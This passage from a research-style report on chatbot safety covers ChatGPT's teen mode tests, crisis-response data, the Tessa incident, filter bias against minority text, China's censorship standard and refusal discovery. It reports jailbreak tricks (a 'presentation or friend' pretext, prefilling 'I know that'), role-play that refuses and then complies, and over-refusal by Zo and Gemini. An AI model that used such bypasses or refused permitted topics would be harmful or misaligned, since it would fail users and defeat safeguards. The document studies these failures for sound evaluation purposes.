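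The age prediction can override the birthdate on an account. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction in ChatGPT to Apply Teen Safeguards*, ChatGPT applies the teen limits when the prediction is uncertain. Adults mistaken for teenagers can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company, but the limits stay in place if they don't. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* describes a long-running argument over whether protecting teenagers in this way requires users to give up privacy.

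OpenAI's announcement of the teen mode gives no error rate for age prediction, and Common Sense Media's researchers found no published safety data on any individual feature. As with filters for rare abuse, even a fairly accurate system could flag more adults wrongly than teenagers correctly. If teenagers held 50,000 of a million accounts registered to adults, a system that detected 90% of the teenagers and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults would move 45,000 teenagers and 47,500 adults into the teen mode. An owner should therefore publish both the share of teenagers its system misses and the share of adults it wrongly flags.

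The best outside evidence comes from *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote as young teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, covering locker combinations, puberty, summer camps and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched any of the accounts to the teen mode, even when testers said they were 13. Some of its replies correctly identified the user as 13.

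A week may be too short for a system that partly relies on a user's habits over time, and a handful of accounts can't establish an error rate. Still, a stated age of 13 is about as clear a signal as someone can give. The replies could also mislead parents, who might see ChatGPT mention their child's age and assume the teen limits were on. On 30 October, after this test, OpenAI said it had strengthened age prediction, which now keeps checking for new signals.

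Identifying a user as a teenager also gives only a rough idea of what that user needs. The institute compared ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds and detected no meaningful difference in the chatbot's language or the topics it would discuss.

### What testers found when they posed as teenagers

In *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, described tests in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds. They gave ChatGPT prompts about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged more than half of 1,200 responses to be harmful. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend.

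In November 2025 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental-health support for teenagers. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognise other mental-health conditions (Common Sense Media, 2025). Meta replied that it had introduced important updates since the test.

The institute's 2026 assessment is more informative because it tested ChatGPT before and after the teen mode launched. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. The mental-health part had 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a telephone hotline. The table shows ChatGPT's responses to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds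 and linked to a parent.

| What the response did | Before teen mode | After teen mode |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

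Hotline referrals fell mainly for a few conditions. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of its responses about depression before the launch and in 3% afterwards. For suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 88% to 77%. It also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although the psychiatrists judged that none of them needed one. The institute worries that teenagers who see many needless referrals may stop reading them.

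ChatGPT was much better at withholding harmful information. It refused to tell a supposed 13-year-old the minimum number of calories to eat or to help her hide signs of an eating disorder from a parent, and it repeatedly urged her to see a doctor. The institute's clinical reviewers found that much of what it wrote in a crisis was sound, and that in some areas it was better than before.

Limits on role-play were less reliable. ChatGPT refused explicit romance but would play a partner who answered the question "Are you cheating on me?" When asked to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, it declined in one sentence and began the scene in the next. Choi and colleagues saw the same pattern of refusing and then answering in business chatbots.

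Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" on 7 October 2026. The rating reflects the strict standard of the Youth AI Safety Institute, which expects a chatbot to detect at least 95% of clear crises because missing one can be fatal. ChatGPT fell short on three of the five severe harms the institute tests for: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. A response that only told a teenager to speak to a trusted adult counted as a miss, so the rating doesn't mean that ChatGPT usually gave dangerous advice.

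OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which drew on a TechCrunch report. ChatGPT is supposed to alert a linked parent when a teenager's conversations suggest a serious risk. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and later added this to its help pages. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. It did receive four alerts on accounts it had used for crisis prompts over several weeks, which suggests that the system responds more to a history of such conversations than to one severe message.

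The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) has weaknesses. The two rounds of tests took place weeks apart, so OpenAI may have changed the underlying model as well as the settings. The institute also did not measure how far its raters agreed with one another. According to the assessment, the institute gets some of its money from industry, including from makers of products it rates, but says that it alone controls its findings.

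The two sides also disagree about whether teenagers should use ChatGPT at all. The institute wants OpenAI to keep them off it until independent tests show that the protections work. OpenAI's earlier *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or getting things done. That is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT should discuss self-harm with them.

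### Should a chatbot refuse someone in distress?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the same share would be about 1.5 million people a week.

The case for refusing is that a chatbot can't examine the person or call for help on the spot, and one bad answer could contribute to a death. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that families have sued OpenAI over conversations they say contributed to their children's harm, which the company disputes. In September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even in creative writing. This would close the loophole of presenting a real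 request as fiction.

The argument against refusing is that some people have nobody else to ask. One of the institute's invented teenagers has lost her mother and lives with an abusive father, so telling her to talk to a parent could be useless or dangerous. An automatic alert to her father could be worse. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, Maples and colleagues (2024) found that 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students had chosen to use Replika and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the chatbot saved anyone. But it suggests that some suicidal people turn to chatbots and value the response.

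Chatbots already answer some questions about suicide and refuse others, but their choices don't match clinicians' judgments of risk. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain and colleagues, 2025), thirteen clinical experts sorted 30 questions into five levels by how much a direct answer might help someone harm themselves. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times.

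None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest-risk group, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest-risk group. In the three middle groups, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between levels of risk. Gemini was much less likely than the other two to answer directly, even when asked for basic statistics, so it would have been little help to someone writing an essay on suicide prevention or worried about a friend. The study used single questions, so it could not show how the chatbots respond as a conversation develops. Common Sense Media has found that ChatGPT becomes less safe in long conversations.

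### When the permitted subject is the dangerous one

In 2023 Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders, gave users dieting advice. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered Tessa on its website and was about to close its telephone helpline. Academic researchers had designed Tessa to lead people through a fixed programme on body image, using prewritten answers. In a trial with 700 women, the programme had reduced worries about weight and shape.

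In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had recommended counting calories, weighing oneself regularly and aiming to lose weight each week. The charity took it offline within days. The company that ran Tessa had added generative AI to its system, so the chatbot also gave answers that the researchers had not approved. The researchers said they had not known about the change.

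An ordinary list of forbidden topics would not have prevented this, because Tessa was meant to discuss food and weight. Its advice was typical of general dieting websites, but it was dangerous for the people likely to read it. Tessa's fixed answers were less flexible than generated ones, but they had been the safeguard, because experts had checked each one with these readers in mind.

Closing the helpline made the failure worse because a charity can refer difficult conversations from a chatbot to trained staff only if it has such staff.

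### Giving the safe part of an answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to train models to avoid the choice between a full answer and a flat refusal. Earlier safety training taught models to make that choice by deciding whether a request was acceptable. This works badly when the same question could come from a worried parent or from someone planning harm, because the model has to guess which one is asking.

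Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from their scores, each answer gets a score for helpfulness, *h*, and another for safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1. The model's reward is their product:

reward = h × s

One of the institute's prompts came from a supposed teenager who has a deep, self-inflicted cut, can't tell their mother and wants to know how to bandage it. The reward for an answer is its helpfulness score (*h*) multiplied by its safety score (*s*), so high helpfulness can't make up for low safety. The scores below are invented to show how this works. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer with instructions for treating the wound in secret might score 0.9 and 0.2, for a reward of 0.18. An answer with instructions for controlling the bleeding,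 advice to get medical care today and a crisis line number might score 0.8 and 1, for a reward of 0.8.

Yuan and colleagues report that a model trained this way was more helpful than one trained to refuse, and safer on questions that could be asked for good or bad purposes. Its unsafe answers were also less severe. But their leading example is a question about igniting fireworks. It is harder to judge which parts of an answer are safe for someone in distress, because that depends on the reader, as Tessa's dieting advice showed. The training also rewards only what its graders detect, so a model could learn to omit dangerous details without learning when to mention a hotline.

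The best reply to someone in distress may also be a question. Before the teen mode, nearly all of ChatGPT's responses to the 201 crisis prompts contained at least one question, often a check on whether the teenager felt faint or was safe. Afterwards, only 13% did. Chatbots also use follow-up questions to keep people talking, and the teen mode largely dropped them. The institute criticised ChatGPT both for dropping the safety checks and for continuing to invite teenagers in crisis to keep chatting. These criticisms are compatible, but addressing both requires distinguishing safety checks, such as "Are you safe right now?", from invitations to keep talking, such as "What else is on your mind?", rather than applying one rule to all questions.

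### What the law requires

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. The law is less clear about whether it covers a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which its makers sell as a tool but some people use as a friend.

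The law requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have and publish a procedure for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, but the law doesn't require the chatbot to refuse to discuss suicide. For users the operator knows to be minors, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The operator must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

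The duties to minors depend on what the operator knows, so a company that never checks ages may owe them to fewer users. In the institute's test, ChatGPT told a user registered as an adult that the user was 13. Courts may have to decide whether an operator counts as knowing what its chatbot writes. Another California law, AB 1043, was written to reduce this uncertainty. As passed in 2025, it requires that from January 2027 operating systems and app stores send a user's age range to apps, and it treats an app's developer as knowing that range once it receives it. The range is based on what someone enters when setting up the device, so it will be wrong if they enter the wrong age.

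A California bill, AB 1064, would have gone further by keeping from minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, fearing that it would amount to a ban. The same month, American senators proposed the GUARD Act, a federal ban on AI companions for minors. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts in users of any age and refer them to crisis services. The institute also mentions a newer California law that will require companies to turn off personalised advertising settings for teenagers, though that law concerns their data more than what a chatbot discusses.

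From July 2027, operators covered by SB 243 must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued. These counts will need careful interpretation, because a chatbot that gave a hotline number to everyone who mentioned attention deficit disorder would make more referrals than one that gave it only to people in danger.

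## Who loses when text or topics are shut out, and can the same tools censor?

Microsoft released its chatbot Zo a few months after withdrawing Tay, and Zo refused to discuss several religions, peoples and politicians. A reporter for Quartz told it "I get bullied sometimes" and got sympathy. When the reporter wrote "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah, but chatted normally about going to church.

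Most of the words Zo avoided were connected with groups that trolls had got Tay to insult, so those groups lost the most from the defence against trolls. Similarly, studies of training data have found that filters meant to remove abuse also remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities, some of it harmless. Better filters only partly solve the problem. Governments can use the same tools to censor political subjects, as China does.

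After Quartz asked Microsoft for comment, Zo reacted less strongly to words such as "Iran" and "Iraq", but it still shut down conversation about other subjects. A chatbot's owner could find such problems before users do by copying the reporter's method of sending pairs of messages that differ only in the name of a group and comparing the replies.

Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018), in *Let's Talk About Race*, argue that blocklists silence talk about race without removing racism. They describe a public blocklist for Twitter bots that discards a post if any part of a word matches an entry. An entry for a slur against Pakistanis also catches "Pakistan", and one for a slur against gay people catches "homogenous". The tool's creator was willing to lose such words to miss less abuse. Schlesinger and colleagues object that blocking "Pakistan" makes a whole country and its diaspora invisible.

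They also found that Zo could offend without using a forbidden word. They told it about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked, with a typo, what it thought. Zo replied "Choctaw", the name of an indigenous people from another part of North America. It had apparently connected the band's name with indigenous peoples in general.

Schlesinger and colleagues would prefer that developers collect many kinds of conversation about race and train chatbots on them. This fits the later finding that pairing hostile messages with good replies works better than deleting the messages. However, they offer arguments and examples rather than measurements, and a blocklist would have stopped many of the slurs that Tay repeated. Their objection to blocklists is strongest when the lists include the names of groups, because people use those names in ordinary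 conversation far more than slurs.

### How harmless words come to look like abuse

A classifier can make the same mistake as a blocklist, even if nobody tells it to avoid any word. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021; not the BlenderBot team) attributes this to the labelled comments that classifiers learn from. Many of the people who label comments don't know African-American English well and mistake it for abuse. Abusive comments also often target minorities, so the names of minority groups are unusually common in them.

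Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 100,000 comments, of which 10,000 are abusive. The word "gay" appears in 500 of the abusive comments and 450 of the harmless ones, so comments containing it are abusive 53% of the time (500 out of 950), compared with 10% for comments in general. If the classifier relied only on this word, it would give every comment containing it a score of 0.53. A developer who removed everything above 0.5 would then remove all 450 harmless comments, which might include a couple's wedding announcement.

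Real classifiers also use the other words in a message, but "gay" would still raise the score. That score is correct for the training comments but too high for a forum where gay people talk to one another, because hardly any messages there that contain the word are abusive.

### What one blocklist removed from the web

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what the obscenity blocklist had removed from C4, the corpus of web pages that Longpre and colleagues later used in their filtering experiments. The list began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%) but 21% of the text, so the removed pages were on average about three times as long as the others, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

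Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a small sample of the removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including some about same-sex marriage.

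They also estimated which variety of English each page most resembled:

| Variety of English | Pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African-American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

These dialect labels are rough, because they come from a statistical model trained on tweets and census data, but the differences are very large. Only 0.07% of the pages left in C4 resembled African-American English. Without the blocklist, the share would have been about 0.11%, so the blocklist removed many of these pages, but the dialect was scarce in the corpus for other reasons too.

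### What happens to the model

Xu and colleagues tested how efforts to make GPT-2 less toxic affected different users. They tried further training on harmless comments, as Gehman and colleagues had, and three methods that use a classifier or a second model while GPT-2 generates text. They tested each method on harmless tweets in African-American English, equivalents in White-aligned English, and harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

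They measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. One method, which steers the model's internal activity, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those mentioning a minority identity. Another method has an adjustable strength. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English without this method, and almost 400 times as high with it at high strength.

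People who compared the models' writing also judged every treated model less toxic than the original but worse at continuing a tweet, especially one in African-American English. The treated models tended to change the subject when continuing those tweets. Someone who speaks the dialect might therefore have to switch to standard English to get a sensible answer.

GPT-2 is small and old, and the figure of 400 comes from an extreme setting, so today's chatbots may behave much better. But developers still train filters on human judgements of what is abusive, so the cause Xu and colleagues identified could affect newer systems.

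### An audit of seven filters and guardrails

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, 2026) tested four pretraining filters and three recent guardrails on sentences from web pages that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. Two of the filters were word lists, including the one used to filter C4, and two were classifiers. The guardrails were language models with about 8 billion parameters each. The table compares sentences about transgender people with sentences about cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth.

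| System | Cisgender sentences flagged | Transgender sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Shutterstock (C4's blocklist) | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma (classifier) | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT (classifier) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail from Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail from Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

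C4's blocklist and all three guardrails flagged the transgender sentences at least about one and a half times as often. They also flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men. For Llama Guard, the rates were 30.1% and 19.4%. The other three systems did not flag transgender sentences more often.

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so C4's blocklist does not remove 77% of all sentences about transgender people. Measured across all sentences, the difference between the groups could even be reversed. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each group, and the filters together flag 100 of the transgender sentences and 200 of the cisgender ones. If C4's blocklist flags 77 of the 100 and 97 of the 200, its rates are close to those in the table, but it has flagged 7.7% of all the transgender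 sentences and 9.7% of all the cisgender ones.

The guardrails, whose decisions matched those of C4's blocklist more closely than those of any other filter, have a similar problem. The sentences about transgender people in this sample may simply have contained more sexual language. The audit shows that these systems treat flagged text about the two groups differently, which is worrying, but it doesn't show how much harmless text about either group a developer would lose.

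The filters also let through text that the guardrails flagged as harmful. Stranisci and colleagues ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. MD-Judge flagged 2,948 of them under its "representation and toxicity" category, which includes hate speech. About a third of Llama Guard's flags were for privacy and another third for intellectual property. None of the filters was designed to detect either, so a developer who wants to keep private information out of training data needs another tool.

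The number of missed toxic sentences is uncertain because it relies on a guardrail's judgement, and people often disagreed with the guardrails. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guardrails flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence describing how doctors examine warts, which the students would have kept.

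The students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences. This sounds high, but they would often have agreed by chance because both usually chose to keep the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The students' kappa was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is only moderate agreement, and it implies that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Their reasons show how hard the decisions were. One advertisement for sex work was marked for removal because it was degrading, while a similar one was to be kept so that sex workers remained visible.

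The researchers also chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. These sentences are harder than average, so the students would probably have kept less of the flagged text in an ordinary corpus. Two students from one university team also can't represent everyone the filters affect. The result is still a good reason for developers to have people read a sample of what a filter removes, which costs little compared with training a model.

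### Would better filters solve the problem?

If the losses come from crude filters, more accurate ones should reduce them, and the audit partly supports this. C4's blocklist was the only pretraining filter that flagged transgender sentences much more often, so a developer might avoid that difference by using Dolma's classifier. But Dolma flagged 50.9% of sentences about people questioning their gender, compared with 23.5% of sentences about men. HateBERT treated all groups alike only because it flagged almost nothing. The guardrails are much larger and more recent than HateBERT, yet they showed the same pattern as the blocklist.

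In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to find out which filters developers used, then tested those filters. The filters reduced harmful text but also left vulnerable groups even less represented in the data.

Better labels would address the cause more directly. For example, a developer could pay people who speak African-American English to label comments written in it. Xu, Pathak and colleagues suggest changing how people label text, but warn that this can cost more. They add that methods for training a fair classifier on biased labels were far from perfect in 2021.

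Token-level filtering, which Rathi and Radford tested on medical text, would reduce the damage from each mistake. A page about same-sex marriage could lose one word instead of disappearing from the training data. But if the classifier wrongly marks the word "gay", the model will learn from the rest of each page without learning to use that word. If the classifier mistakes ordinary features of a dialect for abuse, it may mark words throughout a page. Rathi and Radford's remedy for an inaccurate classifier is to remove even slightly suspicious words, which would make both problems worse.

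Filters will unavoidably make some mistakes because the same words can be an insult from one person and a friendly greeting from another, and a filter usually has no information about who wrote them. Dodge and colleagues point out that some Black speakers have reclaimed a slur that is much more offensive when a white person says it.

Developers can also filter less. Even the strictest filter in Longpre and colleagues' experiments only about halved a model's toxic output, and later training can curb such output anyway, so a strict toxicity filter is hard to justify if it also removes much of what minorities write. Filtering out weapons knowledge is easier to justify because the knowledge is harder to restore and the harm could be much greater. Its mistakes also affect different people, such as patients with diseases whose research is removed as dangerous.

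None of these studies trained two models from scratch, changing only the filter, and compared how well the models served each group. Such an experiment would show how much of the lost text matters to users.

### China's numerical limits

A filter can remove political criticism as easily as abuse. China's national standard for such filtering, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers AI services for the public. It lists 31 risks, many of which would be familiar elsewhere, such as discrimination, obscenity and breaches of privacy. Others are political, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the national image.

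The standard gives numerical limits for training data and for the finished model:

| What the assessor checks | Required result |
|---|---|
| A sample from each data source, before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| At least 4,000 items of training data, checked by people | At least 96% acceptable |
| At least 10% of the training data, checked by software | At least 98% acceptable |
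| Answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| At least 300 questions that the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| At least 300 questions that the model should answer | No more than 5% refused |

A developer must not use a source that exceeds the 5% limit. A website counts as one source, so if 6% of a newspaper's articles contained forbidden criticism, the developer would have to leave out its recipes and football reports as well. The developer then filters the remaining sources again, and may use keywords, classifiers and human checks to do so. For the assessment, the developer should have a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week.

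Without the limit on wrongful refusals, a model could pass by refusing everything. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so it can't avoid those subjects altogether. Its answers also must not contain any of the listed risks. The standard therefore affects what chatbots tell people about politics as well as what they refuse to discuss.

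It is less clear how closely companies follow the standard. In *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that developers will obey all the guidelines while rushing to release new models. Several developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard. China finalised a companion standard on training data at the same time, but CSET had not found its full text published by December 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* notes that the draft companion standard's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

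### Finding out what a model refuses to discuss

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that searches for a model's forbidden topics without access to its training data. The program asks about a sensitive topic and writes the beginning of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. It starts the answer with a claim to remember the full list of forbidden topics, and the model then continues the list.

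The program takes up to ten topics from each list and discards those it already has. Because a model might invent entries, the program then checks whether the model refuses them. For each topic, it has the model write six requests and tries to get them answered. If the model refuses at least half the time, the topic counts as forbidden and becomes the starting point for another search.

The researchers first tried this on Tulu 3, whose developer has published the examples used to train it to refuse, covering 36 topics. The program found 30 or 31 of these topics with 1,000 prompts (the paper gives both figures), while asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28. The topics the program missed were mostly styles of request, such as sharing a dream, rather than sensitive subjects.

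The program was more useful with a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Asking this model directly did not reveal its political restrictions, but the search found that it refused questions about Taiwan and Tibet, protests, human rights, the Covid pandemic and censorship. Meta's Llama 3.3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered questions on those subjects. All three models refused similar requests for help with crimes.

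This DeepSeek model is Llama 3.3 with further training, so its political refusals came from that training rather than from missing knowledge. It normally refused to explain the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. When the researchers started its written reasoning with "I know that", it gave a detailed account. A user who knows this trick can recover the information, but the trick would not work if a developer had removed the subject from the pretraining text.

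The company Perplexity had retrained the same DeepSeek model to remove its political censorship, and its own tests suggested that this had worked. But the search found that the compressed version customers were using refused ten groups of political topics that the full version discussed. Compression stores each parameter less precisely so that the model costs less to run. Perplexity fixed the problem by April 2025.

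Rager and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show whether a developer intended a refusal. It also detects only refusals, so it would miss a model that answers every political question with propaganda. When they wrote, OpenAI, Google and xAI did not let customers write the start of an answer, so outsiders could not use this version of the method on OpenAI's models, Gemini or Grok.

### Are safety researchers equipping censors?

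Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make AI models safer are also building better tools for censorship. They point out that alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend, work whatever the intention is. A developer can use the same training to make a model refuse questions about bombs or about a massacre.

They find possible misuse at each stage of development. Filtering the pretraining text has the deepest effect, while system prompts and guardrails have the shallowest. Journalists saw what appeared to be a guardrail in the Chinese model Yi-Large, which replaced a finished answer criticising President Xi with a refusal.

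Censorship can also spread to models whose developers never chose it. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models avoided some subjects when people wrote to them in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state censorship had shaped the Chinese text available for training. They also give examples from outside China, such as Elon Musk changing Grok to reflect his own politics.

A restriction is misuse under this definition only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge it. By that definition, a bank that openly limits its chatbot to banking isn't censoring anyone, and customers can get help with other topics elsewhere. But a government that imposes a list of forbidden subjects on every chatbot in the country leaves people without an alternative.

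Governments can censor AI without any of this research by banning foreign models, which is one of several objections Ball and Hackemann discuss. But a ban also deprives the country of a useful product, while more precise filters let a government keep the product and remove only the political content. An accurate filter is also harder to notice than a crude one that blocks harmless questions. The improvements that would help the minorities in the audit would therefore also help a censor.

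Another objection is that courts and laws prevent such abuse in democracies. European law, for example, restricts some kinds of manipulation and requires companies to report on risks. Ball and Hackemann reply that laws need enforcement, and that many countries lack them. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech would probably stop the government from imposing censorship, but it may protect a company that slants its own chatbot. Democratic safeguards also don't help people in countries where the government is the censor.

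Ball and Hackemann reject a halt to alignment research because badly aligned chatbots have already been linked to suicides, and because safeguards make it harder for criminals to use these systems. Some people might favor a halt, since nobody expects a word processor to check documents for dangerous ideas. On this view, tricks that bypass a model's refusals protect freedom, much like software that bypasses internet censorship. But the same tricks would help someone who wants to build a weapon, and they can't recover knowledge that the model never had.

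Instead, they want developers to disclose more about how they align their models, and users to learn about the risk of censorship. They also want many competing models to stay available, so that no government or company decides what everyone can learn. Competition seems the best protection where people are free to choose a model. Open-weight models help because others can retrain them, as Perplexity did. Competition protects people less in China, which blocks Western models, and anywhere users don't know what their chatbot leaves out.

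### What should developers and owners disclose?

Researchers have proposed several ways to reveal what a filter removed or what a chatbot refuses to discuss. They differ mainly in how much they depend on the developer's cooperation.

| Proposal | What outsiders would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an account of the removed text, ideally with the text itself (Dodge and colleagues) | Which pages, dialects and subjects the filter removed | Developers fear copyright claims and competitors |
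| Publish filter word lists with flag rates for each group (Stranisci and colleagues) | Whom the filter affects most | The rates can mislead if they cover only flagged text |
| Give training policies and data at least to independent auditors (Ball and Hackemann) | What the developer intended the model to say and avoid | It fails if the state is the censor |
| Search finished models for refusals (Rager and colleagues) | Which topics a model refuses to discuss | It misses slanted answers and missing knowledge |

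Dodge and colleagues followed their own advice and published three versions of C4, one before any cleaning, one cleaned without the blocklist and one cleaned with it. Anyone could then look for losses that the original researchers had not considered. Few commercial developers are likely to release their text, but they could still publish figures. *Deep Ignorance* reports how many terms its blocklist contained, how much text each step removed and how often the filter was wrong on a test set. A company could report the same figures and add results for different dialects and groups.

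Chatbot owners have less excuse for secrecy. A bank that restricts its chatbot has already listed the permitted and forbidden subjects, so it could easily show customers a short version. It shouldn't publish the exact words that trigger a filter, because people could then avoid them. A developer likewise shouldn't publish a detailed list of dangerous biology terms, but could show it to auditors.

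China's standard requires chatbot services to tell users about their intended uses, their limitations and the models they run on. Services must also keep records for assessors to examine. But the transparency rules don't require them to publish the most important facts, which are the keywords they use and the questions their models must refuse.

Disclosing what was removed matters most for pretraining text, because users can't easily detect what is missing. When a chatbot refuses to discuss a massacre, users can at least tell that someone restricted the subject. But a chatbot that never learned about the massacre may give a vague or false answer, which a search for refusals would miss.
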